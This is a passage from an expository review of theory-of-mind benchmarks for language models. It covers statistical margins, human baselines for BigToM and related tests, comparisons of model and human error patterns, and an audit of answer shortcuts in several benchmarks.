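Here, m is the number of items per template, and ρ is the average correlation between a model's results on two items from the same template. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information. The table shows this number for 5,000 items, with 25 per template and made-up values of ρ.

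| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | Margin for a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | ±0.8 points |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 1,471 | ±1.5 points |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 610 | ±2.4 points |
| 1 | 25 | 200 | ±4.2 points |

If a model's results on the 25 items from a template have a correlation of even 0.1, the items provide less than a third of the information that 25 independent items would. At a correlation of 1, the model gets all 25 right or all 25 wrong, so the items after the first add no information.

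The effect of shared passages on margins of error varies widely between tests. Miller calculated these margins for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for shared passages made the margins about three times as wide, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, the margins grew by only a tenth.

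The correlation can also be negative. A model that always names the original state gets one item right in every pair of true-belief and false-belief items, so its average is exactly 50% whichever stories the test contains. Calculating the margin from the data is therefore better than assuming a correlation. One way is to draw whole templates at random, with repeats, and recalculate the score thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Chung and colleagues did this with 5,000 draws and found that, without the control questions, GPT-3.5 led Jev by 1.8 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 3.5.

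They calculated that interval from the difference between the two models on the same questions, which is usually more precise than comparing two separate intervals. Suppose one model scores 90% and another 86% on the same 200 items. If the scores are treated as independent, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of 6.4 points. If the models tend to miss the same items, with a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 4.5 points, which is still too wide to show which model is better.

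NIST, the US standards institute, recommends mixed models, which estimate each item's difficulty along with each language model's ability. In a test with 22 language models and three benchmarks, mixed models gave more precise estimates than simpler methods. Asking the same question several times also makes estimates more precise, but only by averaging out the randomness in a model's own answers. In an example from Miller, four answers per question halve the variance of the estimate, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

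All of these intervals describe how the score might change with more stories from the same generator, so a margin of two points doesn't apply to the model's performance on plots the generator can't produce.

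## Collecting human answers on the same items

Whether 80% is a good score for a model depends partly on how people do on the same items. Researchers therefore collect people's answers to those items, called a human baseline. They use the baseline for three purposes, each of which calls for different people: checking the answer key, finding out how hard the items are, and comparing the pattern of human answers with a model's.

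### Choosing the people

Careful readers are best for checking an answer key. *SimpleToM* (2024), a set of short stories about what people know and do, screened 100 crowd workers by having them judge five sample stories, some of them flawed. Five of its researchers had agreed beforehand on which judgements were acceptable. Only the 19 workers who gave acceptable judgements on all five stories could go on to check the 3,600 generated stories. Workers chosen this way are good at spotting bad items, but their accuracy would be a poor estimate of how people in general do, because they were selected for agreeing with the researchers.

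*TactfulToM* (2025), a test about white lies, recruited separately for checking its conversations and for measuring human performance. For the check, 21 screened readers judged whether the conversations made sense. Three people read each conversation, and at least two had to approve it. To measure human performance, the study recruited nine crowd workers and some graduate students.

Researchers need a broader sample to find out how hard a test is for people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the model. To compare patterns of human and model answers, researchers need many human answers to each item, as in Trott and colleagues' study, and they need to keep the items on which people disagree.

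### Two sets of human answers to BigToM

Gandhi and colleagues recruited 20 people online for BigToM's baseline. The participants read instructions and an example, took a comprehension quiz, and each answered 40 questions in about 21 minutes. All of their stories stated the character's initial belief. The backward-belief items ask what a character believes given what she does. Participants answered 82% of the true-belief versions and 72% of the false-belief versions correctly. Gandhi and colleagues attributed the errors to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character had learned of the change.

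Twenty people answering 40 questions each give 800 answers, fewer than the 1,200 items in the six main conditions. If the questions were divided evenly among the conditions, each condition got about 133 answers. The margin of error would then be about seven points for each score and ten for the difference between two scores. The true margins are wider because each person gave several of the answers.

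The human baseline also covers only one version of the stories, the one that includes the initial belief. On backward true-belief items in that version, people scored 82%, while GPT-4 scored 62% without an example and 57% with one. GPT-4's 86% on these items comes from stories that leave out the initial belief, so it isn't directly comparable with the human score.

Kim and colleagues, who re-annotated BigToM in 2025, had far more participants. They gave their 510 participants no tutorial, to avoid biasing them. They describe the 600 stories as a random sample in the main text, but as the first 100 of each of the six types in the appendix. Each participant was supposed to rate 30 stories, which would give about 25 ratings per story, but the average was 13. Perhaps many people didn't finish, or the researchers discarded some of the data.

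The table shows the average agreement for each story type and its standard deviation across stories. The last column shows the standard deviation we would expect if all stories of a type were equally hard and agreement varied only by chance. For an average agreement p and 13 ratings, this is √(p(1 − p)/13).

| Type of item | Average agreement | Standard deviation | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
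| Forward belief, false-belief version | 94% | 11 points | 7 points |
| Forward belief, true-belief version | 78% | 14 points | 11 points |
| Forward action, false-belief version | 69% | 22 points | 13 points |
| Forward action, true-belief version | 90% | 10 points | 8 points |
| Backward belief, false-belief version | 79% | 17 points | 11 points |
| Backward belief, true-belief version | 68% | 21 points | 13 points |

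### Agreement with the key or with one another

"Agreement" can mean that people give the same answer as one another or that their answers match the key. In the story about Azola's parcel, the keyed answer is that she believes it contains a scarf. If 12 of 13 people answer "the book", 92% give the same answer but only 8% match the key. A researcher who keeps items with high agreement among raters would keep this one, even though its key is wrong.

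Test-makers measure both how well people agree with each other and how well they agree with the answer key. For *OpenToM* (2024), whose characters have personalities and preferences, three people answered five questions about each of 100 stories, and the researchers reported how well each pair agreed. Ying and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the re-annotation, measured agreement with the key.

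Kim and colleagues don't define the term, but their figures suggest that they also meant agreement with the key. If they had meant the share of people who chose the more popular of the two answers, it couldn't fall below 50% on any story. Shares that average 69%, as for false-belief action items, would then have a standard deviation of at most √((0.69 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.69)), or about 24 points. The reported 22 points is so close to that limit that people would have to be nearly unanimous or almost evenly split on nearly every story. Agreement with the key can range from 0% to 100%, so a standard deviation of 22 points would be unremarkable. The six averages also have a mean of 80%, close to the 82% agreement with the key that Ying and colleagues found on their own sample of BigToM.

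### Why the two studies disagree

If that reading is right, the two studies got opposite results on backward belief. People did ten points better on the true-belief version in the original baseline and eleven points worse in the re-annotation. The re-annotation's difference has a margin of error of about five points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The original difference is no larger than its margin of error, so it could be due to chance, but the two results are 21 points apart, more than chance would usually produce.

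The instructions are one possible cause. In a backward story, the reader has to work out whether Noor saw the swap. Without an example or a quiz, people may read less closely and assume that her belief hasn't changed. They would then get the false-belief version right and the true-belief version wrong, which fits the re-annotation.

On the forward-belief items too, people's answers matched the key 94% of the time for false-belief questions but only 78% for true-belief ones, even though the character explicitly sees the change in the true-belief story. A few bad stories can't explain this gap, because agreement varied between stories only slightly more than chance would predict. Perhaps the question seemed too easy and people suspected a trick, as Rakoczy and Schidelko think children do. But people did better on the true-belief version of the action questions, so they weren't choosing the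 original state every time.

The scoring rule may also have contributed. If Gandhi and colleagues scored people by the rule they used for models, the 72% is a joint score, so it could not have been higher than the 82% for true-belief items. People's score on false-belief items alone might then have been higher than their true-belief score, as it was in the re-annotation.

A difference in story version is a less promising explanation. Kim and colleagues don't specify whether their stories stated the initial belief, but leaving it out raised GPT-4's true-belief score and lowered its false-belief score. If people react the same way, leaving it out would have widened the original gap instead of reversing it.

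Researchers could test the effect of instructions by giving everyone the same stories and randomly choosing who gets the example and quiz. They would also need to score the two versions separately.

### Keeping only the items people agree on

Kim and colleagues read the stories and found that those with less than 90% agreement often made no sense or had debatable answers, so they kept only the 249 with more than 90%. They needed items with defensible answers to test whether their prompting method made models more accurate. The 90% cutoff removes stories like Azola's, on which a model would be marked wrong for a sensible answer.

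It also removes good items. Suppose that one participant in ten clicks at random. With two options, a random click is wrong half the time, so even on a perfectly clear story each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. A story with 13 ratings passes if at most one is wrong, since 12 out of 13 is 92%. The probability of this is

0.95¹³ + 13 × 0.05 × 0.95¹² ≈ 0.86

so the rule would discard about 14% of perfectly clear stories. If each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, it would discard 38%.

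Filtering items by agreement loses more when it removes stories that are uncertain for good reason, such as the one in which Mei's dive doesn't settle whether she expects to find a pearl. We can learn something about how people weigh evidence from how they divide on such a story, and a model that is as unsure as they are resembles them more than one that is always certain. Ying and colleagues argue that tests of human-like reasoning should keep such items and even seek them out. They also distinguish stories that leave the answer open, like Mei's, from questions that people read in different ways, like Azola's. A rule based only on agreement treats both kinds the same.

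It would be better to have someone read each item on which people disagree, fix or drop it if the wording is at fault, and otherwise keep it with the share of people who chose each answer. *Jev-ToM* kept the disputed cases on record in a follow-up that collected three human judgements on each of 249 questions. The majority answer matched the key on 219 questions, and the other 30 had no majority. The paper cautions that such agreement does not establish that an answer is correct.

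Multiple-choice answers can also hide doubt. If 13 people each think there is a 60% chance that Mei expects a pearl, all 13 will choose "pearl", and the item will look clear. Ying and colleagues therefore had participants rate each answer from 0 to 100 and say separately how confident they were. On some items about irony and fantasy, people confidently disagreed with one another, giving ratings near both ends of the scale.

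### When a model scores higher than people

Suppose that people match the answer key 70% of the time and a model 95%. The human figure is realistic, because human agreement with the key averaged 69.7% across the nine tests that Ying and colleagues examined, including BigToM. Whether the model is better than people depends on how people's wrong answers are distributed across the items.

If each person gets a different 30 items wrong, the majority will still answer each item correctly. In that case, the model makes fewer mistakes than a typical person.

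But people may all agree with the key on the same 70 items and reject it on the other 30. To score 95%, the model must match the key on at least 25 of those 30, so it agrees with people on only 65 to 75 of the 100 items. It predicts the key author's answers better than people do, but if the author was wrong about the 30 items, its high score is a fault because it comes partly from repeating the author's mistakes.

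People might also be unanimous on 40 items and evenly split on 60, which again gives an average human score of 70%. Those 60 items may have no right answer, in which case the model's score on them measures how often its answers match the author's.

On BigToM's false-belief action items, people in the re-annotation matched the answer key 69% of the time. GPT-4, which also wrote the actions that serve as answers, scored 81% when the story left out the initial belief and 92% when it included it. Neither the people nor GPT-4 saw an example first. The human figure varied much more between stories than chance would predict (22 points against 13), so people's departures from the key were concentrated in certain stories. GPT-4 may have misjudged what a person would do in those stories, or they may just be hard. To find out, researchers could explain the official answer to the people who rejected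 it and see whether they still think the character would act differently. Someone who had made a slip would probably accept the correction.

This problem is much smaller when the answers follow from fixed rules. Getachew and Saparov had 12 undergraduate and graduate students answer questions about 50 StorySim stories each, and the students averaged 96%. About 24 of the 600 answers were wrong, and most of those were probably slips, because the rules determine where Bob last saw Alice go. A model that scored 99% on the same stories would therefore be more accurate than the students. Like the human check of ExploreToM's event lists, the result is also good evidence that people can answer the questions, but it is weaker evidence of how the general public would do.

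### Practical choices

The number of people needed depends on what the researchers want to estimate. With 13 ratings, an item that 80% of people get right has a margin of error of about 22 points. That is enough to find an item with a badly wrong answer key, but not to compare a model's uncertainty with people's. Fifty ratings would reduce the margin to 11 points. Gandhi and colleagues paid $114.40 for 800 answers, or about 14 cents each. At that price, collecting 50 answers to each of 100 stories would cost about $715 and require 125 people. For studying patterns, this is a better use of money than collecting a few answers to each of thousands of stories.

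People and models should also get the same help. The original BigToM baseline should be compared with models' scores when they are given one example, and the re-annotation with their scores when they are given none. StorySim's prompt explains that characters in the same place see where the others go, and that there is always enough information to answer. People need to know this too, since a cautious reader might otherwise reasonably say that the question can't be answered from the story.

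Twelve students can show that a task is possible for people who are used to tests, but a claim about "human performance" needs a broader group. Dropping participants who give unexpected answers about beliefs would raise the human score, because those are the answers being scored. It is safer to screen for inattention with questions about the events themselves, such as which milk the coworker put in the pitcher, and to decide before the study how many mistakes are too many.

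If people can't look back at a long story while they answer, their score partly measures how well they remember it, whereas a model has the whole text available. StorySim's standard stories have 100 events, so a student who reads 50 of them reads about 5,000 sentences. Question order can also matter. *TactfulToM*'s participants saw each conversation with all its questions at once, so an earlier question could have given them a hint about a later one.

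*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, requires researchers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's. These details would be just as useful here. For StorySim, it would also help to know whether the students could take notes, because tracking two characters' moves is much easier with notes than from memory.

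## Testing whether model and human answers follow the same pattern

Two respondents who both score 80% may have missed completely different items. To find out whether a model answers as people do, researchers therefore have to compare inference patterns, meaning how answers vary across conditions and items, as well as total scores.

### GPT-4 and people on BigToM

In 2023, Gandhi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's abilities "mirror human inference patterns, though less reliable", and that the other models struggled. They compared GPT-4's average scores in six conditions with those of the 20 people in their baseline. The table shows GPT-4's averages without step-by-step reasoning.

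| Type of item | Belief stated, no example | Belief stated, one example | Belief left out, no example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief, true-belief version | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| Forward belief, false-belief version | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Forward action, true-belief version | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Forward action, false-belief version | 92% | 100% | 81% |
| Backward belief, true-belief version | 62% | 57% | 86% |
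| Backward belief, false-belief version | 77% | 92% | 53% |

People, who read only stories that stated the character's initial belief, got 82% of the backward true-belief items and 72% of the false-belief ones right. On the same stories, GPT-4 scored 62% on true belief and 77% on false belief, so the false-belief items were harder for people but easier for GPT-4. This order depended on the prompt. When Gandhi and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step, it scored 76% and 63%, doing better on true belief as people did. When they gave it an example, which people also had, its advantage on false belief grew, with scores of 57% and 92%. When the example included reasoning, it scored 81% and 85%, still higher on false belief. Without an example, GPT-4 also did better on true belief when the stories left out the initial belief, but people never saw those stories.

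The human figure of 72% may also be a joint score. If it is, the comparable GPT-4 figure is its joint score on these items, which was 40% without an example. GPT-4's scores would then fall in the same order as people's, but only because a joint score can never be higher than the true-belief score. Either way, the backward items give the claim little support.

The claim is better supported as a comparison between GPT-4 and other models. When the belief was stated and the prompt included no example or step-by-step reasoning, text-davinci-003 got only 27% of the true-belief versions right on forward belief and 31% of the false-belief versions right on forward action. GPT-4 got more than 90% right in all four forward conditions and did worse on backward belief, as people did. But backward items require more inference, so they would probably be harder for any respondent, however it reasoned.

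GPT-4's results look more human next to those of the people who re-annotated BigToM for Kim and colleagues in 2025. If their "agreement" means agreement with the answer key, these people did better on the false-belief version for forward belief and backward belief, and on the true-belief version for forward action. With the plain prompt and stories that stated the initial belief, GPT-4 did better on the same version as people in all three pairs. Across the six conditions, its scores correlate with theirs at 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.96. The correlation falls to 0.37 when the stories leave out the initial belief. Six averages are too few to show whether GPT-4 and people have the same inference pattern.

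### Profiles, effect sizes and correlations

A condition profile, the list of average scores by condition, is more informative if researchers vary several features together. For example, the last sentence of a story might describe either what John thinks or where he looks. A model might do better with "thinks" when John missed the move and worse when he saw it. These effects could cancel out in its average score for "thinks" but would show up in the profile.

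An effect size measures how far a feature shifts the answers. If 80% of people choose the original place when John has missed the move and 20% when he has seen it, the effect is 60 percentage points. If the model's figures are 55% and 45%, its effect is in the same direction but is 10 points, a sixth of the size.

An effect can run in the same direction in models and people but differ greatly in size. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with published human results on 13 psychological tasks. In one task, the respondent has to name the colour of a word and ignore what the word says. When the word named a different colour, people's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, while the models' average fell from 93% to 56%.

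Profiles and effect sizes average over stories, so they don't show whether people and a model respond alike to particular stories. To test this, researchers calculate the correlation across items between how often people chose the original place and the log odds that the model gave it. The square of the correlation, R², is the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's answers account for.

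A high R² may just mean that people and the model are usually right. In a test with both true-belief and false-belief items, the right answer varies from item to item, so even a list of the correct answers would correlate strongly with the answers of competent people. Researchers can control for this by calculating the correlation separately in each condition. They can also test whether the correct answers and the model's log odds together predict human answers better than the correct answers alone.

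### Agreement on errors

*Beyond accuracy*, a study of how people and neural networks recognise images, measures whether two respondents make mistakes on the same items. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two respondents agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose they each answer 80 of 100 two-choice items correctly. If their errors are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 items (0.8 × 0.8) and both to be wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they do agree on 68%, kappa is 0. If they agree on 90%, it is

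κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

In that case, they share 15 of their 20 errors. If they share none, they agree on 60% of the items and kappa is −0.25.

Kappa is not very informative when a model makes almost no mistakes. If people get 80 of 100 items right and the model gets 98, kappa can be at most about 0.15, even if people also missed both items the model got wrong. Several models are already this accurate on the cleaned version of BigToM, so a low kappa there would not show that their errors are unlike people's.

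The formula also treats all wrong answers the same. This doesn't matter on two-choice items, but on a test with fifteen options, such as Hi-ToM, two respondents can both be wrong for quite different reasons, so researchers should compare which wrong answers they chose.

### The limit set by human disagreement

People don't all make the same mistakes, so a perfect match isn't a sensible target for a model. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), another image study, the average kappa between pairs of the ten human observers was 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. A kappa of 0.4 between a model and a person would be well below the maximum of 1 but not far below the human average. *LAION-C* (2025), which also tests image recognition, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 as evidence that people and machines still behave quite differently. How large a difference those values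 show depends on how well people agree with each other on the same images.

The result also depends on whether researchers compare the model with individuals or with a group average. Averaging the answers of ten people removes much of the individual noise, so a model may match the average more closely than it matches any one person. To make the comparison fair, researchers can compare each person with the average of the others in the same way.

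For a correlation across items, researchers can estimate the limit by dividing the participants randomly into two halves and correlating the halves' average answers. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full sample's averages is

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

and the highest correlation we can expect from a model is the square root of the reliability. If the halves have a correlation of 0.6, the reliability is 0.75 and the limit is about 0.87. A model with a correlation of 0.65 would then have reached three quarters of the limit. Even a model at the limit would only match people's answers, and might compute them quite differently.

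### What 613 people and 41 models did

The most detailed comparison on false beliefs uses the 192 passages that Trott and colleagues later gave to 41 open-weight models. The passages and human answers come from *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?*, for which 1,156 people each read a single passage, so that nobody could learn from earlier items, and filled in the last word of a sentence such as "Sean thinks the book is in the". Of the 613 people in the final sample, 82.7% gave the correct place, while GPT-3 scored 74.5%.

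The size of this gap depends on which participants are included. The researchers excluded 513 people who could not correctly name the object's first and last locations. Three quarters of the wrong answers to these check questions named neither location, so many of these people were probably not paying attention. When the researchers included them again and dropped only answers that named neither location, human accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

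The 82.7% is probably the better estimate for attentive readers, but the rule also excludes people who read carefully and misremembered a location. GPT-3's 74.5%, by contrast, covers all passages, including the 14% on which it failed the same check. A stricter comparison would apply the same rule to people and GPT-3.

In 2026, Trott and colleagues compared these human answers with those of the 41 models. Fourteen models were reliably sensitive to what the character knew. The best were versions of the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 13B, which scored 74.5%, as GPT-3 had. The eight-point gap between these models and people would have a margin of error of about seven points if all answers were independent, but the passages come from only twelve scenarios, so the true margin is probably wider. On the other hand, picking the best of 41 models tends to overstate its ability.

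A clearer difference was that whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers more than any model's. Trott and colleagues also tried to predict each person's answer from a model's log odds, the wording of the passage and the order in which it mentioned the places. Adding whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction for all 41 models, so no model's log odds fully captured how the character's knowledge affected people's answers.

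The best model accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers across items. Some of the rest is noise, because an average of only about three people read each passage. Suppose 83% of people would choose the original place in every false-belief passage and 17% in every true-belief one. With three readers per passage, even a perfect prediction of these percentages would account for only about 70% of the variation in the observed percentages. Trott and colleagues used log odds, for which the limit may be different, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 26%.

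Part of that 26% comes from people and the model both getting items right. Once the prediction included what the character knew, adding a model's log odds improved it modestly for some models and not at all for others. So the log odds gave little extra help in predicting which passages people would get wrong.

The verb "thinks" had a more similar effect on people and models. Using it instead of a phrase such as "looks for" multiplied the odds of choosing the original place by about 2.8 in people and about 2.9 in the median model. The human effect was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects. Trott and colleagues suggest that learning from language could explain this effect in people. Their models' experience of language was not enough to produce an effect of knowledge as large as in people.

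The effect in humans was typical of the models as a group, but individual models varied enormously, and a few showed the opposite effect. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect and also predicted people's answers better overall, so a model can become better at predicting people's answers while showing a stronger effect than people do.

Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger open models, most with 70 billion parameters or more. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, but their accuracy ranged from 58% to 73%, no better than the best smaller models. The researchers did not test closed frontier models such as GPT-5, because outsiders can't check how companies trained them. They acknowledge that these models might do better, so the results don't show that current frontier models do worse than people on these passages.

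### One total, several different profiles

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on the same 192 passages. The table shows the accuracy of three sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

| Condition | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, action verb | 4% | 54% | 83% |
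| False belief, "thinks" | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, action verb | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Average | 57% | 64% | 73% |

The average score rises steadily with model size, but the pattern across conditions changes. The smallest of these models usually names the object's real location unless the sentence says "thinks". The 13B model does well in two conditions, but in true-belief stories with "thinks" it names the wrong place four times out of five. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that adults also find true-belief passages slightly harder than false-belief ones, but the difference is much larger in models.

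Using "thinks" instead of an action verb lowers accuracy on true-belief passages for both people and the 13B model, but in the model the effect is strong enough to outweigh what the character saw. The model's accuracy falls from 90% to 19%. If people got 85% of these passages right with an action verb, an effect of the size that Trott and colleagues measured would reduce this to about 67% with "thinks".

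In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' sample, later training to follow instructions partly corrected models' weakness on false-belief passages without "thinks". Training them to reason made that weakness worse and lowered true-belief accuracy. The lower true-belief accuracy is consistent with OpenAI's o1 results on the reworded version of ToMi, where it got nearly all false-belief questions right but only half of the true-belief ones.

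Some unusual errors appear only when researchers ask about another character. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) asked OLMo 2 13B about Marta instead of David. Marta moved the wine herself, so she must know where it is. But when the sentence began "Marta thinks", the model tended to favour the garage. It also favoured the original place when David had a false belief, as if Marta shared his mistake.

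The model usually answered correctly when asked where the object was at the start and end, and who had moved it, but it could not reliably identify who had first put it away. Rivière and colleagues describe its picture of the situation as incoherent. They have no human answers to these new questions, but an attentive reader who knew that Marta had moved the wine would be unlikely to say she would look for it in the garage. The usual question about David would not have revealed this error.

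### Perfect scores and flatter slopes

Hou and colleagues reused the false-belief items and human data from Strachan and colleagues' 2024 comparison of GPT and LLaMA2 models with people. People got 98% of the false-belief stories right, and the models averaged 77%. Depending on how Hou and colleagues presented the stories, between 16 and 34 of the 54 models answered all 14 main items correctly, so these items alone cannot distinguish those models from the best human participants.

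The accompanying check questions were harder for both people and models. People got 67% of them right and models 30%, a wider gap than on the belief questions. The 30% is an average over all the models, so it doesn't show how the models with perfect scores on the main items did. A researcher would have to look at each of those models' answers to find out whether it had trouble with the story despite its perfect score.

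They also used a task from EPITOME, a collection of theory-of-mind tests that Jones, Trott and Bergen published in 2024 with human results. In this task, respondents answer questions about mental states nested up to seven levels deep, such as what one person thinks another knows. People's accuracy fell by about 1.7 percentage points per level, while the models' fell by only 0.4. Taken alone, this smaller drop suggests that models handle nesting better.

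The control questions have the same number of levels but don't concern mental states. The models did better on the mental-state questions at some levels and on the controls at others, so Hou and colleagues don't interpret the slope as a sign of better reasoning about minds. They also didn't test people on their adapted versions of the tasks, so some of the differences may come from the format.

### Closed models in 2026

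Hou and colleagues also left out closed models. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) includes them in a test where the respondent has to plan actions that give a character a particular belief. GPT-5 scored higher than people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored slightly lower than people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Each planning item in the study has a matching question-and-answer version, so the researchers can check item by item whether a model that fails one also fails the other. They don't compare the items that models failed with those that people failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the human participants have similar totals, but the study doesn't show whether they failed the same items.

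*CogToM* compares the models' average accuracy on each type of task with how often two human experts gave the same answer. The two figures are close for most types, so models generally do worse where the experts disagree more. But on some types where the experts agreed more than 90% of the time, the models averaged only 30% to 80%. On tasks about perception, the experts always agreed and the models scored below 30%. This comparison can't show how closely any one model follows the human pattern, because it averages several models and measures whether two experts agreed, not whether most people answered correctly.

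Researchers have compared model and human answers more closely outside theory of mind. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared the answers of gemma-4-12b, a small open model, with people's answers to everyday reasoning questions. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, the model's answers correlated with individual people's answers as strongly as people's answers did with one another's. The same method would work for questions about false beliefs.

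For the strongest models, such a study would need items that people disagree on, like the story of Mei the pearl diver, because a model that is nearly always right makes few errors to compare.

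## Answers that can be reached without reasoning about beliefs

A model may answer nearly every question correctly by using a pattern the generator left in its stories, without working out what the characters believe. Test-makers need to check for this, and also for whether a model's frequent wrong answers may come from errors in tracking who was in which room rather than in reasoning about beliefs.

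### How a regularity becomes a shortcut

A generator computes each answer from the events of the story, but it also sets details unrelated to belief, such as how many rooms to include and which character to ask about. If such a detail correlates strongly enough with the answer, a model can rely on it instead of reasoning about beliefs. The simplest case is a story with only one room, where a respondent can correctly answer "In which room will Beth search for the apple?" without considering what Beth saw or believes.

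Regularities in longer plots are harder to notice. In the stapler story without the phone call, Ruth leaves while the stapler is in the drawer. Omar moves it to the cupboard and leaves, and Lena then moves it to the box. Where does Ruth think Omar thinks Lena thinks the stapler is? The right answer is the drawer, which one can find by ignoring Omar and Lena and looking up where the stapler was when Ruth left. This works because a nested belief changes only if everyone in the chain witnesses the event, and Ruth was the first to leave.

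If the question instead starts with Omar and asks where he thinks Lena thinks Ruth thinks the stapler is, the same rule gives the cupboard. The right answer is still the drawer, because Omar and Lena both know that Ruth missed the move. If a generator usually begins its questions with the first person to leave, the rule will give the right answer to thousands of them. It also works if nobody moves the object between the first departure and the departure of the person named first in the question.

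### An audit of eight tests

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, published in June 2026, reports an audit prompted by an odd result. The researchers had trained a model on Hi-ToM, and it got more than 95% of the third- and fourth-order questions right but only 89.5% of the first- and second-order ones, which should be easier. When they read the items, they found the rule from the stapler example, which is to name the place where the object was when the first person in the question left. Following this rule gives the correct answer to 95% of all Hi-ToM questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

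They then searched eight tests for similar rules. They gave a language model a small sample of stories, questions and answers, spread evenly over question types and answers, and asked it to propose shortcuts. They turned each proposal into a short program and ran it on questions they had set aside. A rule h counted as a shortcut if its accuracy A(h) met the condition

A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.2

and the difference was statistically significant. A₀ is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. On a test with two equally common answers, a rule has to get 70% right to count. On Hi-ToM, with its 15 options, about 27% could be enough. A separate check measured how much surface features, such as an option's length or the words it shares with the story, reveal about which option is correct.

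The audit found shortcuts in ExploreToM, FANToM, Hi-ToM and ToMi, although ToMi had been designed to avoid them. It found none in OpenToM, *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025), or the two tests that combine text with video of people in a household, MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM. On the four tests with shortcuts, the rules scored over 10% higher than GPT-4o.

| Test | Rule | Accuracy where the rule applies |
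|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's place when the first person in the question left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | If the question asks for a room, name the only or most prominent one | 98% |
| ExploreToM | If it asks for a container, name the last one mentioned | 72% |
| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", name the last container | 100% |
| ToMi | If it contains "beginning", name the first container | 98% |
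| FANToM | If it asks whether someone knows a fact, say yes if the excerpt contains their name | 85% |
| FANToM | In two-option factual questions, reject the option with "does not provide" | 100% |

The Hi-ToM rule is a much more serious problem than the ToMi rules because it can be used to answer questions that are supposed to require reasoning about nested beliefs. ToMi's questions with "really" or "beginning" are about facts, so naming the last or first container is the right way to answer them. The audit reports that the two ToMi rules score 75% overall, but does not give their score on belief questions alone.

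ExploreToM falls in between. Its room questions make up 58% of the audited items and its container questions 42%, so the two rules together answer 87% correctly (0.58 × 98% + 0.42 × 72%). These shares add up to 100%, so the audited sample apparently included none of ExploreToM's yes-or-no questions. ExploreToM uses stories chosen because models failed on them, yet two crude rules answer most of the questions, which shows that a test can be hard for a model without requiring reasoning about beliefs.

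The four tests that passed may have shortcuts that the search missed. The researchers estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts, and a rule that beats guessing by 15 points would not have counted as a shortcut.

### What models learn from these tests

The team trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, a small open model, on ExploreToM to see what a model learns from such material, then tested them on Hi-ToM as well.

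| Training on ExploreToM | 3B: ExploreToM | 3B: Hi-ToM | 7B: ExploreToM | 7B: Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| On the correct answers | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Rewards for correct answers, with written reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Rewards for correct answers, without reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

Every training method raised the ExploreToM score above 93% and lowered the Hi-ToM score. The larger model had almost no advantage after training, whereas on OpenToM it beat the smaller one by about six points. This would be expected if both models had learned rules too simple to need the extra capacity. A language model rated the logical consistency of the trained model's written reasoning on ExploreToM at 1.0 out of 10, down from 4.5 before training.

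The drop on Hi-ToM conflicts with Sclar and colleagues' training run, which nearly doubled a Llama model's score on the same test. The two runs used different models and may have used different mixes of questions. Sclar and colleagues found that training on ExploreToM helped most with ToMi when every story had at least one question on which the characters' beliefs differed. Whether training on ExploreToM does harm therefore probably depends on which of its stories are used.

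In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained the 7B version of Qwen2.5 on 900 items, nearly all first- to third-order questions, and tested it on Hi-ToM. Before training, with step-by-step reasoning, it got 66% of first-order questions and 34% of fourth-order questions right. Afterwards it got 73% of first-order questions right and 94% of fourth-order ones, which it had never practised. Two results suggest that this gain did not come from learning to reason about nested beliefs: the model did worse with one belief than with four, and its score on another test, OpenToM, barely changed, from 59.2% to 59.9%.

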